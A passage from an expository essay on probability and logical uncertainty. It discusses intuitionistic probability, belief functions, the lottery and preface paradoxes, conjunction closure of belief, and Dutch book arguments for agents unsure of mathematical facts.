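| not p | {b} | 0.2 |
| p and not p | empty | 0 |
| p or not p | {a,b} | 0.5 |
| not not (p or not p) | {r,a,b} | 1 |

The probabilities of p and "not p" add up to 0.5, as axiom 4 requires. The last two rows show that a sentence can be much less probable than its double negation.

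Every measure on this five-element algebra that satisfies the axioms comes from weights on the three stages. The weights of a and b are the measures of {a} and {b}, and by axiom 4 the measure of {a,b} is their sum. The weight of r is 1 minus that sum, which is nonnegative by axiom 3. Weatherson suggested weighted Kripke trees as a general semantics but left open whether every intuitionistic probability arises from one.

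Suppose the agent learns "p or not p", which intuitionistically means that someone has settled the conjecture. The ratio formula gives P(p given p or not p) = 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and "not p" gets 0.4. Conditioning removes r and leaves classical probabilities on the other two stages.

### What the missing half measures

Weatherson's bettors do not know whether inquiry will ever reach a later stage, which suggests reading each stage's weight as the chance that inquiry reaches that stage and goes no further. P(p) is then the chance that someone proves Goldbach's conjecture, P(not p) is the chance that someone refutes it, and the weight of 0.5 on r is the chance that nobody ever does either. The weight on r cannot be the agent's probability of being at r now, because the agent knows that the question is open, and r would then have all the weight and p would have probability 0.

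On this reading, the 0.5 is the probability that the question stays open forever, not a measure of ignorance about whether the conjecture is true. Suppose that inquiry goes on forever and includes checking every even number in turn. Any counterexample would eventually turn up, so if the question stays open forever, the conjecture is true. The agent should then add the 0.3 for a proof to the 0.5 for the question staying open, and be 80% confident that Goldbach's conjecture is true, even though the conjecture's intuitionistic probability is only 0.3.

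The gap can be even wider in the earlier example of an unknown quantity that we can measure to any finite precision. Let the quantity be a uniformly random point between 0 and 1, and put an open interval of length 0.1/2ⁿ around the nth fraction on some list of all the fractions in that range. The union U of these intervals has total length at most 0.1. But every interval between 0 and 1 contains a fraction, so no nonempty open set lies outside U, and the value of "not U" is the empty set. The probabilities of U and "not U" therefore add up to at most 0.1. An agent can be at least 90% sure that the point lies outside U while knowing that no measurement can confirm it.

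One could instead read the weights as degrees of support from the evidence. An agent with no evidence about p puts all its weight on r and gives both p and "not p" probability 0. An agent with strong and evenly balanced evidence might give them 0.5 each. Classical probability would usually give 0.5 in both situations, whereas the weight on r distinguishes them. But the axioms do not determine how much weight should move from r to a when a computer checks another billion even numbers. Without a rule for that, a weight of 0.5 on r indicates little more than that the agent is ignorant.

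A classical reasoner can express everything in the example. The weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are an ordinary probability distribution over three outcomes, and P(p) is the classical probability of "someone proves p". The classical reasoner can also give probability 0.5 to "nobody settles p", which no intuitionistic sentence built from p expresses. The advantage of the intuitionistic version is that the rules for combining such claims follow from the logic.

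### Belief functions

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a different way of giving low values to both a sentence and its negation. A *belief function* is defined from *masses*, non-negative numbers that sum to 1 and are each attached to a non-empty set of possibilities. The degree of belief in A is the total mass on sets in which every possibility makes A true. For Goldbach's conjecture, masses of 0.3 on "true" alone, 0.2 on "false" alone and 0.5 on the set containing both give a degree of belief of 0.3 in the conjecture and 0.2 in its negation.

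| Sentence | Belief function | Intuitionistic probability |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| not p | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| p or not p | 1 | 0.5 |

The mass on the pair of possibilities corresponds to the weight on r. The two theories differ only in whether it counts toward "p or not p". It does for a belief function, because the disjunction is true in both possibilities, but not for an intuitionist, because neither disjunct has been established. Belief functions therefore keep classical logic and give up additivity for incompatible sentences, while Weatherson keeps additivity and gives up excluded middle. Both satisfy the conjunction bounds.

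Weatherson argues that Shafer and others who wanted low belief in both p and "not p" had no need to abandon the addition rule. Shafer assigned degree 0 to a sentence without evidence because he held that belief should be proportional to evidence, and philosophers who hold such views often prefer intuitionistic logic anyway. This will not persuade someone who finds "Goldbach's conjecture is true or false" obvious. For that person, the belief function correctly assigns the sentence 1, and the addition rule must be given up.

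### Doubt about which logic is correct

Jehle and Weatherson (2012), in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, use intuitionistic probability for an agent that is unsure whether classical or intuitionistic logic is correct. Let x be the agent's confidence in classical logic, P₁ its probabilities on the assumption that classical logic is correct, and P₂ its probabilities on the assumption that intuitionistic logic is. Its overall probability for a sentence is

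P(A) = x P₁(A) + (1 − x) P₂(A).

Suppose x is 0.9. Conditional on classical logic being correct, the agent puts 0.6 on stage a, 0.4 on stage b and nothing on r. Conditional on intuitionistic logic being correct, it puts 0.5 on r, 0.3 on a and 0.2 on b. The mixture puts 0.05 on r, 0.57 on a and 0.38 on b, so "p or not p" has probability 0.95.

The mixture always satisfies the axioms for intuitionistic logic. Classical logic proves everything that intuitionistic logic proves, so P₁ and P₂ both satisfy these axioms, and averaging preserves the equations and inequalities. Jehle and Weatherson conclude that anyone who doubts classical logic even slightly should have intuitionistic probabilities.

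They apply this to a dispute about perception. *Dogmatists* hold that if it looks to you as if p, you may believe p without first having a reason to trust your eyes. Let E be "it looks as if p" and C be "if E, then p". The experience alone would then seem to justify believing C. But in classical probability, learning E can never raise the probability of C, because it rules out only the cases where E is false, and C is true in all of those.

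If the agent puts a little weight on an unsettled stage, learning E can raise it. In the table, the agent is again 90% confident in classical logic.

| Stage | If classical | If intuitionistic | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| unsettled | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| E and p | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.855 |
| E, not p | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0095 |
| p, not E | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.038 |
| neither | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.0475 |

C fails at the unsettled stage, because inquiry could still lead to the stage where E holds and p does not. It holds at the second, fourth and fifth stages, so its probability in the mixture is about 0.94. Given E, its probability rises to 0.855/0.8645, or about 0.99. The purely classical agent's probability for C starts at 0.99 and drops very slightly.

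Jehle and Weatherson state that such weights exist for every x below 1. Their theorem is correct, but the weights in their proof do not establish it. At x = 0.9, those weights lower the probability of C from about 0.91 to about 0.90. Jehle and Weatherson miss this because they swap the two sides of the inequality. Weights like those in the table repair the proof, with less weight on "E, not p" as x approaches 1.

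It is less clear that the repaired theorem helps the dogmatist. The whole increase comes from removing the 0.05 probability on the unsettled stage, and the agent's estimate of how often appearances mislead is the same as the classical agent's. Smith's *Intuitionistic Probability and the Bayesian Objection to Dogmatism* also argues that Jehle and Weatherson's conclusion is premature.

For mathematics, the important limitation is that their agent is never unsure whether a given proof exists. It is unsure which logic is right, but it knows what follows from what in each one.

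### Updating on events

Conradie and colleagues study how several agents' probabilities should change after an event that some of them only partly observe. They are interested in facts that people settle by a procedure, such as whether a contract is valid. A court ultimately decides this, but it may declare that it has no jurisdiction and leave the question unanswered. They consider intuitionistic logic better suited to such facts than classical logic.

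The classical version of their update first gives each pair of a state and an event the product of three numbers: the agent's probability for the state, its probability that this event was the one that occurred, and the chance of the event in that state. It then drops the impossible pairs and rescales the rest.

For example, an agent gives probability 0.6 to a manuscript's proof being correct. A referee passes a correct proof with probability 0.9 and a flawed one with probability 0.2. The agent hears the verdict unclearly and then gives probability 0.7 to "pass" and 0.3 to "fail".

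| State and event | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| correct, pass | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.378 | 0.690 |
| correct, fail | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.018 | 0.033 |
| flawed, pass | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.056 | 0.102 |
| flawed, fail | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.096 | 0.175 |

The probability that the proof is correct rises from 0.6 to about 0.72. If the agent had heard "pass" clearly, it would have risen to 0.54/0.62, or about 0.87.

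Conradie and colleagues translate both steps into algebra, so that neither needs a list of states. Forming pairs becomes taking one copy of the algebra for each event, and dropping pairs becomes treating elements as equal if they differ only on what has been dropped. The translated steps also work for finite Heyting algebras with Weatherson's measures, and Conradie and colleagues give a complete set of axioms for the resulting logic. In these algebras, excluded middle may fail for facts but must hold for claims about what an agent considers possible. An agent may therefore have no settled answer about whether the contract is valid, but it is always settled whether the agent considers a valid contract possible.

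### Unproved theorems still get probability 1

None of this helps an agent that has not yet found a proof. Weatherson's second axiom gives every theorem probability 1. If the logic includes the axioms of intuitionistic arithmetic, known as *Heyting arithmetic* (HA), that includes every theorem of HA, however long its shortest proof.

HA has fewer theorems than PA, but it can carry out the same computations. It therefore settles the 10^100th digit of π and whether 2^67 − 1 is prime, so intuitionistic probability allows no more uncertainty about either than classical probability does.

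The same is true of Goldbach's conjecture. It has the form "every number has property φ", where a program can check φ for any given number. PA and HA prove exactly the same sentences of this form, so the earlier argument about coherent probabilities based on PA carries over to HA. The weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are legitimate only if p is a letter with no arithmetical meaning, or if the conjecture is independent of HA and hence true.

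Some theorems of PA do become open to doubt, such as "PA is consistent or it is not." HA proves a disjunction only if it proves one of the halves, and it proves neither half of this one. The classical proof takes one line, so an intuitionist who withholds full belief from the sentence does so on principle and not for lack of time to work it out.

One might hope to weaken the axioms by counting only short inferences as entailments. Axiom 3 prevents this. Take a proof with a million lines, and let Lₖ be the conjunction of its first k lines. Each Lₖ entails the next in a single step, so

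1 = P(L₁) ≤ P(L₂) ≤ … ≤ P(L₁₀₀₀₀₀₀),

and the last line also has probability 1. An agent that respects every one-step inference is certain of everything that a chain of such steps can reach.

The remaining option is to restrict entailment to propositional logic plus whatever the agent has proved so far, as Hacking and Garber did in different ways. The weighted frame then describes an agent that is unsure about Goldbach's conjecture. But it is the restriction that allows this uncertainty, and it does so in classical probability too.

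## Whether believing each of many claims commits one to their conjunction

Mathematicians often say that they believe a lemma, or that they don't, without giving a probability or an algebraic value. The principle that anyone who believes A and believes B should also believe "A and B" can lead from a large number of sensible beliefs to an absurd one if we apply it many times. Yet the principle seems obvious, and representations that preserve meets fit it well.

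### The lottery and the preface

In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. If that is high enough for belief, a person should believe that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on. By conjunction closure, they should then believe that every ticket will lose, although they know that one will win. The philosopher Henry Kyburg published this *lottery paradox* in 1961 with a million tickets, and *Against Belief Closure* uses the 1,000-ticket version. A stricter standard for belief does not help because, as *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013) explains, a lottery with 1/ε tickets causes the same problem for a threshold of 1 − ε.

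The *preface paradox* can be stated without numbers. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, took it from a textbook on the foundations of mathematics whose preface includes an admission that the book contains errors. Suppose an author believes each statement in a new book. If readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, the author also has good reason to believe that some statement in this one is false. Each belief is reasonable, but they cannot all be true. Makinson tentatively suggested that the example shows only that each belief is rational, not that the whole set is.

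### A proof with 1,000 lemmas

Suppose a theorem says that none of 1,000 equations has a whole-number solution, and its proof has one lemma for each equation. The theorem is then equivalent to the conjunction of the lemmas. The arguments are long, and a mathematician who knows how often such arguments go wrong gives each lemma probability 0.999. (She is coherent only over the cases she has not yet ruled out.)

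The *uncertainty* of A is u(A) = 1 − P(A), the probability that A is false. "A and B" is false when at least one of A and B is false. Adding u(A) and u(B) counts the cases where both are false twice, so

u(A and B) = u(A) + u(B) − P(neither A nor B) ≤ u(A) + u(B).

Adding one lemma at a time gives

u(A₁ and … and Aₙ) ≤ u(A₁) + … + u(Aₙ).

The argument for full coherence used this *sum rule*, which extends the lower conjunction bound to any number of sentences. *The Logic of Uncertainty* (Edgington 1995) illustrates the rule with two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 long, in a matchbox of length 1. If the matches lie lengthwise, they must overlap by at least 0.7. Likewise, the conjunction of two claims with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 must have a probability of at least 0.7.

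The table shows the probability of a conjunction of lemmas that each have probability 0.999.

| Lemmas | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.905 | 0.999 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.606 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.999 |

The theorem has probability 0.999 if all the lemmas depend on the same doubtful calculation, so that they are either all true or all false. It has probability 0 if it is certain that exactly one lemma is false, as exactly one ticket wins a lottery. If mistakes in different lemmas are independent, it has probability 0.37. *Epistemic Phase Transitions* (2020) applies the same arithmetic to the steps of a proof and traces the argument back to David Hume. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, a proof with more than 700 steps probably contains an error.

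The author of a long book could claim only that nearly all of its statements are true. With 1,000 independent lemmas, the chance that more than ten are false is about one in 100 million. But this weaker claim does not help the mathematician, because a single false lemma makes the theorem false.

### Thresholds and filters

The simplest way to connect belief with probability is to say that an agent believes A when P(A) is at least some threshold t between 1/2 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* reports that Richard Foley named this the *Lockean thesis*, after similar remarks by John Locke. With t = 0.999 and independent lemmas, the mathematician believes every lemma but not the theorem.

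In an algebra, we can instead say that an agent believes a sentence when its value lies in a *filter*. A filter is a non-empty set of elements with two properties:

- If it contains x, it contains every element above x.
- If it contains x and y, it contains their meet.

In the earlier algebra of low, middle and high digits, the four sets that contain M ({M}, {L,M}, {M,H} and {L,M,H}) form a filter. An agent with this filter believes the claim "the digit is at least 4", which has the value {M,H}, and the claim "the digit is at most 6", which has the value {L,M}. The agent also believes their conjunction, that the digit is 4, 5 or 6, because the meet of the two values, {M}, is in the filter.

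The claims that pass a probability threshold do not generally form a filter. With the earlier probabilities and a threshold of 0.6, {L,M} and {M,H} pass, but their meet {M} has probability 0.3 and does not.

If the valuation preserves meets, the claims whose values lie in a filter are closed under conjunction, by the definition of a filter. But the definition does not determine which filter an agent should use. In a finite algebra, the meet of all the elements of a filter is also in the filter, so choosing a filter amounts to choosing a strongest belief, from which all the others follow.

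A filter that contains all 1,000 lemmas must contain the theorem, however improbable the theorem is. So if the lemmas are independent, a mathematician who accepts closure must either believe a theorem that is probably false or withhold belief from some lemmas that are almost certainly true.

### Giving up closure

Kyburg rejected closure under conjunction and joked that its defenders suffered from "conjunctivitis". Some of them would reserve belief for what is certain, but Kyburg replied that this would leave us with almost no beliefs about the world (reported in Makinson 2012, *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*). On Kyburg's view, the mathematician can believe all 1,000 lemmas without believing the theorem. If there were 10,000 independent lemmas, she would also believe that at least one was false, like the writer in the preface paradox.

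A proof uses its lemmas together, so one might object that believing each separately is not enough. *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) accepts that anyone who uses an argument must accept the conjunction of its premises, and notes that a threshold rule already reflects this. The threshold can depend on what is at stake. If nobody will bet at odds longer than 10 to 1, a probability above 0.9 has the same practical effect as certainty. At that standard, the mathematician can safely combine any 99 of her lemmas, but the sum rule gives no guarantee for all 1,000 together.

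Another worry is that inconsistent beliefs imply everything. Makinson replies that an agent who never conjoins its beliefs avoids this, though it misses many useful conclusions. He prefers to treat conjunction as a "lossy" rule, like image compression. Each use may lower the probability, but the sum rule limits how much. Conjoining an uncertain claim with a certain one loses nothing. He would tolerate a known inconsistency if it takes many beliefs to produce it and removing it would mean giving up a lot. For example, an author could delete statements until an error was unlikely, but little of the book would remain.

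Without closure, the mathematician cannot reason just from her belief in certain lemmas. She must also track how uncertain they are and how many she has used.

Some philosophers have tried to keep closure by making exceptions to the threshold rule. The simplest exception excludes any probable sentence that is inconsistent with those already accepted. But then what a person accepts can depend on the order in which she considers the sentences. Suppose a trustworthy referee reports that exactly one of the 1,000 lemmas is false but does not say which. The mathematician accepts the report and works through the lemmas in order. She accepts the first 999 and has to conclude that the last one is false. If she had started from the other end, she would have concluded that the first was false. *Probabilistic Acceptance* makes the same objection using lottery tickets.

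Igor Douven proposed a subtler exception, under which one may not believe any member of a set if every sentence in it is highly probable by itself but not given the others. This rules out believing that a particular ticket will lose. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Kevin Korb that it rules out far too much. Let A be one of the lemmas, and take an unrelated lottery with 1,000 tickets. For each ticket i, form the sentence "A is false, or ticket i loses". A and these 1,000 sentences are all highly probable. But since some ticket wins, the 1,000 sentences together imply that A is false. Similarly, A and any 999 of them imply that the remaining one is false. A therefore belongs to a set of the kind Douven excludes, so the mathematician may not believe it. The same argument works for every sentence that is probable but not certain.

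### Belief as stably high probability

Hannes Leitgeb keeps closure under conjunction by requiring a belief's probability to be stable. In one version of his theory, an agent believes A exactly when the probability of A would stay above 1/2 whatever the agent learned, provided the agent did not already disbelieve it. Leitgeb proves that such beliefs are closed under conjunction as long as the agent does not believe a contradiction. The agent also believes a claim exactly when the claim is at least as probable as the agent's logically strongest belief, so the threshold for belief changes from one situation to another.

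With finitely many cases, each having a positive probability, there is a simple test for whether B can be the strongest belief. Suppose the agent learns only that either w, one of the cases in B, or some case outside B is the true one. The probability of B becomes

P(w) / (P(w) + P(not B)),

which is above 1/2 only if P(w) is greater than P(not B). Every case in B must therefore be more probable than all the cases outside B together.

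With 500 independent lemmas, the case where all are true has probability 0.61, and the other cases have 0.39 in total. The mathematician may therefore believe every lemma and the theorem. The same holds for up to 692 lemmas. With 693, the probability that all are true falls just below 1/2, and she can no longer believe any individual lemma.

With 1,000 lemmas, the strongest belief she may have about them is that they are not all false:

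1. Cases with the same number of false lemmas are equally probable, so B must contain all of them or none.
2. Suppose B contains the cases with at most k false lemmas. Each case with k false lemmas is 999 times as probable as each case with k + 1.
3. Unless k + 1 is 1,000, there are at least 1,000 cases with k + 1 false lemmas. Together they are more probable than a single case with k, so B fails the test.
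4. If k + 1 is 1,000, the only case outside B is the one in which every lemma is false, and B passes.

This is an extreme form of scepticism about lemmas that each have probability 0.999. It also depends on which cases the agent distinguishes. If the only question is whether lemma 1 is true, she may believe that it is. But if the only question is whether all the lemmas are true, she may believe that some lemma is false, which has probability 0.63. Closure holds within each question, but a proof that combines lemmas requires carrying beliefs from one question to another, which she can't do.

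Closure is easier to keep when a few cases have most of the probability. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) discusses *big-stepped* probabilities, in which each case is more probable than all the less probable cases together, as with the earlier weights 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15. The most probable case then has more than half the total probability, so a sentence is more probable than not exactly when it is true in that case. The values of such sentences form a filter. But the lemmas do not have big-stepped probabilities, because many cases are equally probable.

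Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly keep closure by comparing cases. Their rule discards a case if some other case is more than a fixed number of times as probable, and the agent believes whatever is true in all the remaining cases. If the number is 100, the rule discards every case except the one in which all the lemmas are true, which is 999 times as probable as its closest rivals. The mathematician then believes the theorem even though its probability is only 0.37. If the number is 1,000, she believes only that at most one lemma is false, which has probability 0.74. The rule can therefore require belief in something that is probably false, but it has the advantage that an agent can revise its beliefs directly and get the same result as by conditioning its probabilities and applying the rule again.

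### Necessity measures

In *Numerical Representations of Acceptance*, Dubois and Prade (2013) define an agent as accepting A when it has more confidence in A than in "not A". They also require acceptance to be closed under conjunction, so that accepting two sentences implies accepting their conjunction. As measures of confidence, probabilities generally fail this requirement, but *necessity measures* satisfy it.

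A necessity measure starts from a degree of possibility between 0 and 1 for each case, with at least one case at 1. The necessity N(A) is 1 minus the highest possibility of any case in which A is false. A case that makes "A and B" false makes A false or B false, so

N(A and B) = min(N(A), N(B)).

For any threshold above 0, the set of sentences with necessity at or above that threshold is therefore closed under conjunction. If every lemma has necessity 0.999, so does the theorem, and adding another 9,000 such lemmas doesn't change this.

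These numbers can be read as ranking beliefs by how reluctant the agent is to give them up, not as chances of error. *Comparative Uncertainty, Belief Functions and Accepted Beliefs* (2013) connects necessity with this ranking, which Peter Gärdenfors called *epistemic entrenchment*. On this reading, the mathematician holds the theorem exactly as firmly as the lemma she would give up first. That is reasonable, because she could not give up the theorem without giving up at least one lemma.

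The minimum failed as a truth function partly because of pairs such as "the digit is odd" and "the digit is even". Necessity avoids this problem because N(A) and N(not A) need not add up to 1. For an unknown digit of π, both sentences can have necessity 0.

However, a necessity measure cannot represent small risks that add up. Suppose the referee again reports that exactly one lemma is false. The conjunction of the lemmas then has necessity 0, so by the minimum rule at least one lemma must also have necessity 0. If the mathematician has no reason to single one out, all 1,000 must have necessity 0, and she can no longer accept any of them. A probability function can still give each lemma 0.999 and their conjunction 0.

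### Believing only what has been proved

Closure under conjunction seems harmless if a mathematician believes only what she has proved. In a Kripke frame, the values that contain a given stage form a filter, so if two claims hold at that stage, their conjunction does too. In the example, the mathematician believes the theorem once she has proved all 1,000 lemmas. Before that, she believes only that the lemmas together imply it. Edgington likewise regards closure as harmless if belief implies complete certainty.

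But the mathematician may already have a written proof of every lemma. She gave each lemma probability 0.999 because such proofs sometimes contain mistakes. If a sentence counts as proved only when its proof is correct, she cannot be sure which of her lemmas qualify. If it counts as proved once the proof has passed her checks, closure again requires her to believe a theorem to which she gives probability 0.37.

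The mathematician could treat every checked lemma as having probability 1. Their conjunction would then have probability 1, by the sum rule. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Roorda's objections to identifying belief with probability 1. If a lemma had probability 1 for her, she should accept a bet that pays her one dollar if the lemma is true and costs her a million if it is false. Conditioning could also never lower her confidence in it, even if someone later found a gap in its proof.

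A better defence is that proofs can be far more reliable than the example assumes. In *Reliability of mathematical inference*, Avigad (2019) looks to mathematical practice to explain how informal proofs can meet the standard of correctness set by formal derivations, which are complex and fragile. If checking reduced the uncertainty of each lemma from one in a thousand to one in a million, the sum rule would guarantee the theorem a probability of at least 0.999. If a computer checked all the lemmas, most of the remaining risk might come from a fault in the program. The lemmas would then tend to fail together, which would bring the theorem's probability closer to that of a single lemma.

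Even if proofs were perfectly reliable, this position would leave out many of the opinions that guide research. A mathematician who gives Goldbach's conjecture a probability of 0.98 doesn't believe it in this sense, just as she doesn't believe a conjecture to which she gives 0.5.

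## Whether incoherent beliefs about logic lead to sure loss

In 1700, a mathematician who trusted Mersenne might have paid 0.9 for a ticket worth 1 if 2^67 − 1 is prime. The number is composite, so the ticket was worthless in every case consistent with arithmetic. But neither the buyer nor the seller could have known this, since nobody had yet shown it. Whether the buyer's loss was sure depends on whether we count only the cases consistent with arithmetic or all those the buyer could not rule out.

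Ordinary bets raise the same question. Hosni and Landes (2023), in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*, recall Émile Borel's remark that it makes sense to be uncertain about how a coin has landed until one sees it. Someone who has seen tails can sell a ticket on heads for 0.5 without risk, but nobody would call the buyer irrational for paying that price.

Those who fault the mathematician can point out that the person who saw the coin has evidence the buyer lacks, whereas a bettor who factors 2^67 − 1 uses only rules of arithmetic that the buyer already accepts. Excusing the mathematician's ignorance would also excuse an agent that prices A at 0.6, B at 0.7 and "A and B" at 0.2, since that agent has presumably missed a logical fact too. Betting arguments then could not support even the conjunction bounds.

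The best reply is that the bettor needs to know different things to make these Dutch books. From the prices 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 alone, the bettor can tell which tickets to buy and which to sell, and the agent could make the same check. If an agent prices all ten values of a digit of π at 0.1, the bettor cannot tell this from the prices and has to compute the digit first.

Trying to be coherent without computing the digit doesn't help the agent either. Suppose a bettor who knows the digit trades one ticket on each of the ten possible digits. If the agent prices every ticket at 0.1, it loses 0.9 on the correct digit and 0.1 on each of the other nine, for a total of 1.8. If it instead picks a digit at random, prices it at 1 and prices the rest at 0, it loses nothing when it is right and 2 when it is wrong. It is right one time in ten, so its average loss is also 1.8. The agent therefore loses because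 it has not done a computation, and the loss is little evidence about its judgement.

### A bettor who knows no more than the agent

The forum post *Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments* suggests an opponent who is as ignorant of logic as the agent. The agent searches for contradictions for a limited time, and its prices only have to be consistent with the ones it has found. If it has found that "not A" is contradictory, the price of A must be 1. If it has found that A and B contradict each other, the price of "A or B" must be the sum of their prices. This resembles Hacking's proposal, and it allows the mathematician of 1700 to set any price between 0 and 1.

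The post leaves open whether these conditions rule out every Dutch book, and notes that they cover only contradictions within one sentence or between two. Suppose the agent finds that A, B and C cannot all be true, although any two of them seem compatible. If it pays 0.9 for a ticket on each, it spends 2.7 on tickets that pay at most 2 in total. It has broken neither rule, yet a bettor with the same knowledge can take at least 0.7 from it. To rule out such losses, we have to check all the tickets together in each case the agent still considers possible.

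### Paris's theorem

Each allowed case determines what every ticket pays. In classical logic, for example, the tickets on p and "not p" pay either (1, 0) or (0, 1). Paris (2001), in *A note on the Dutch Book method*, gave a general proof of the Dutch book argument that also applies to modal, intuitionistic and paraconsistent logics. (Modal logics deal with necessity and possibility, and in paraconsistent logics a contradiction does not imply everything.) In the form that Hosni and Landes give, prices avoid a Dutch book exactly when they are a weighted average of the payoffs in the allowed cases, with non-negative weights that sum to 1.

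If the prices are a weighted average of the payoffs, the agent's average gain on any set of bets, using the same weights, is zero, so it cannot lose in every case. Conversely, if the prices are not such an average, a bettor can make the agent lose in every case. The prices of n tickets are a point in n-dimensional space, and the weighted averages form a solid whose corners are among the cases. Since the agent's point lies outside this solid, a flat surface separates the two, and the coefficients in the surface's equation give the number of each ticket the bettor should buy or sell.

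This proof assumes that there are finitely many tickets and payoff patterns, that the agent will buy or sell any quantity at its posted prices, and that it will accept several bets together if it accepts each one separately. It makes no assumptions about "and", "or" or "not".

Describing the safe prices by the usual laws of probability takes more. Gil Sanchez, Gyenis and Wroński (2022), in *Nonclassical Probability, Convex Hulls, and Dutch Books*, state three sufficient conditions for a language with finitely many sentence letters:

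1. Every ticket pays either 0 or 1.
2. The ticket on "A and B" pays 1 exactly when the tickets on A and on B both do, and the ticket on "A or B" pays 0 exactly when they both do.
3. A entails B exactly when the ticket on B pays at least as much as the ticket on A in every case.

The safe prices are then exactly those that satisfy Weatherson's four axioms for the logic in question.

The result can change if tickets may also pay 1/2. Gil Sanchez and colleagues study a three-valued logic in which "x and not x" is half true when x is. Its safe prices obey a further law, which relates x and y to the contradiction "x and not x and y and not y":

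P(x) + P(contradiction) = P(x and y) + P(x and not y).

Suppose an agent prices x at 1/3, the contradiction at 1/12 and each of the other two sentences at 1/4. If each ticket pays up to 12, the agent sells tickets on the first two for 4 and 1 and buys tickets on the other two for 3 each. The payoffs cancel in every case, so the agent always loses 1.

The theorem does not settle the dispute over the digit of π, because we still have to choose which cases count.

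### Tickets that pay on proof

Suppose a ticket on a conjecture p pays 1 when someone proves p, and a ticket on "not p" pays 1 when someone refutes it. The two tickets cannot both pay, and possibly neither ever will. This leaves three possible outcomes, weighted below as in the Goldbach frame.

| Outcome | Ticket on p | Ticket on "not p" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody settles p | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
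| someone proves p | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| someone refutes p | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

The average payoffs are 0.3 and 0.2, so by Paris's theorem these prices are safe. A classical bettor who buys both tickets for 0.5, expecting one of them to pay 1, loses 0.5 if nobody settles the conjecture. In general, any two non-negative prices that sum to at most 1 are safe. Prices of 0.7 and 0.5 are not, because a bettor can sell the agent both tickets for 1.2 and never owe more than 1.

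Weatherson illustrates this with tickets on whether O. J. Simpson murdered his wife. The prize earns interest from the day of the bet, so the buyer loses nothing by waiting. It could still be reasonable to quote less than 50 cents for each of the two one-dollar tickets, because the answer may never be known. Weatherson credits Gilbert Harman with observing that calling these quotes incoherent would beg the question, because it assumes that one of the tickets must pay.

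His own Dutch book argument compares lists of tickets. An agent is incoherent if it puts a lower value on one list than on another that can never pay more. Consider a list with tickets on A and B, and another with tickets on "A or B" and "A and B". Whatever anyone proves, the two lists pay the same amount, so they must have the same value, which is his fourth axiom. For the converse, he proves that the prices of k tickets add up to

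P(at least 1 pays) + P(at least 2 pay) + … + P(all k pay).

If one list always pays at least as much as another, it is at least as likely to pay any given amount or more, so its total value is at least as high.

Weatherson calls it "obviously unrealistic" to value a list by adding up its prices. He also assumes that the bettors are logically proficient, so that if a ticket on A pays and A entails B, a ticket on B pays too. But someone may prove a lemma years before anyone notices that it implies a conjecture. Until someone notices, a ticket on the lemma has paid and a ticket on the conjecture has not, even though the entailment requires the conjecture's ticket to cost at least as much. Paris's theorem still applies to such payoffs, but the prices that avoid sure loss no longer follow the axioms.

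Suppose a ticket on p costs 0.3 and a ticket on "not p" costs 0.2. The price of a ticket on "p or not p" then depends on when it pays. If it pays only when someone proves or refutes p, it must cost 0.5. If a classical judge decides, it pays immediately, because the sentence is a theorem of classical logic, so it must cost 1. The prices 0.3 and 0.2 avoid sure loss under either rule, and under the second they are values of one of Shafer's belief functions. Hosni and Landes report a theorem of Jean-Yves Jaffray that if a ticket pays when the available information classically entails its sentence, the prices that avoid sure loss are exactly the belief functions. On this betting interpretation, Shafer and Weatherson disagree only about when a ticket on a disjunction should pay.

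### Questions that nobody settles

De Finetti required bettors to agree in advance on what would verify or disprove the sentence they bet on. Flaminio, Godo and Hosni, in *Zero-probability and coherent betting*, formalize this requirement using states of information and transitions between them. A sentence is a *fact* if the current state already decides it. It is an *event* if it is still open and, for every way the world could be, inquiry can reach a state that correctly decides it. It is *inaccessible* if inquiry can never decide it. They prove that a safe price for a fact is its truth value, and that a safe price for an inaccessible sentence is 0, because the buyer would never be paid.

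Their model covers only finite propositional languages, but we can apply the idea to tickets that pay if a statement is proved from ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, it proves neither the Continuum Hypothesis nor its negation, so tickets on both are worth 0, and we can't tell from their prices how plausible the agent finds the hypothesis. The agent could bet on whether set theorists will adopt a new axiom that settles it, but that would be a bet on their behavior rather than on the hypothesis itself.

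Flaminio and colleagues give an example from physics in which the conjunction of two events is inaccessible. An observer can learn an electron's position or its energy, but not both. A ticket on a particular position and a ticket on a particular energy may each deserve a positive price, but a ticket on their conjunction is worth 0. Anyone who gave probability 1/4 to each of the four combinations of truth values for the two events would pay 1/4 for the ticket on the conjunction, which never pays.

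Bettors could agree to refund the price of a ticket if nobody settles the question. With the weights above, the price of p should then be 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and that of "not p" 0.4. A bettor who buys both tickets from the agent at the old prices of 0.3 and 0.2 gains 0.5 if someone settles the conjecture and gets a refund if nobody does. The agent can therefore lose but never gain, which Negri (2018) calls a *weak Dutch book* in *A Dutch Book theorem for partial subjective probability*.

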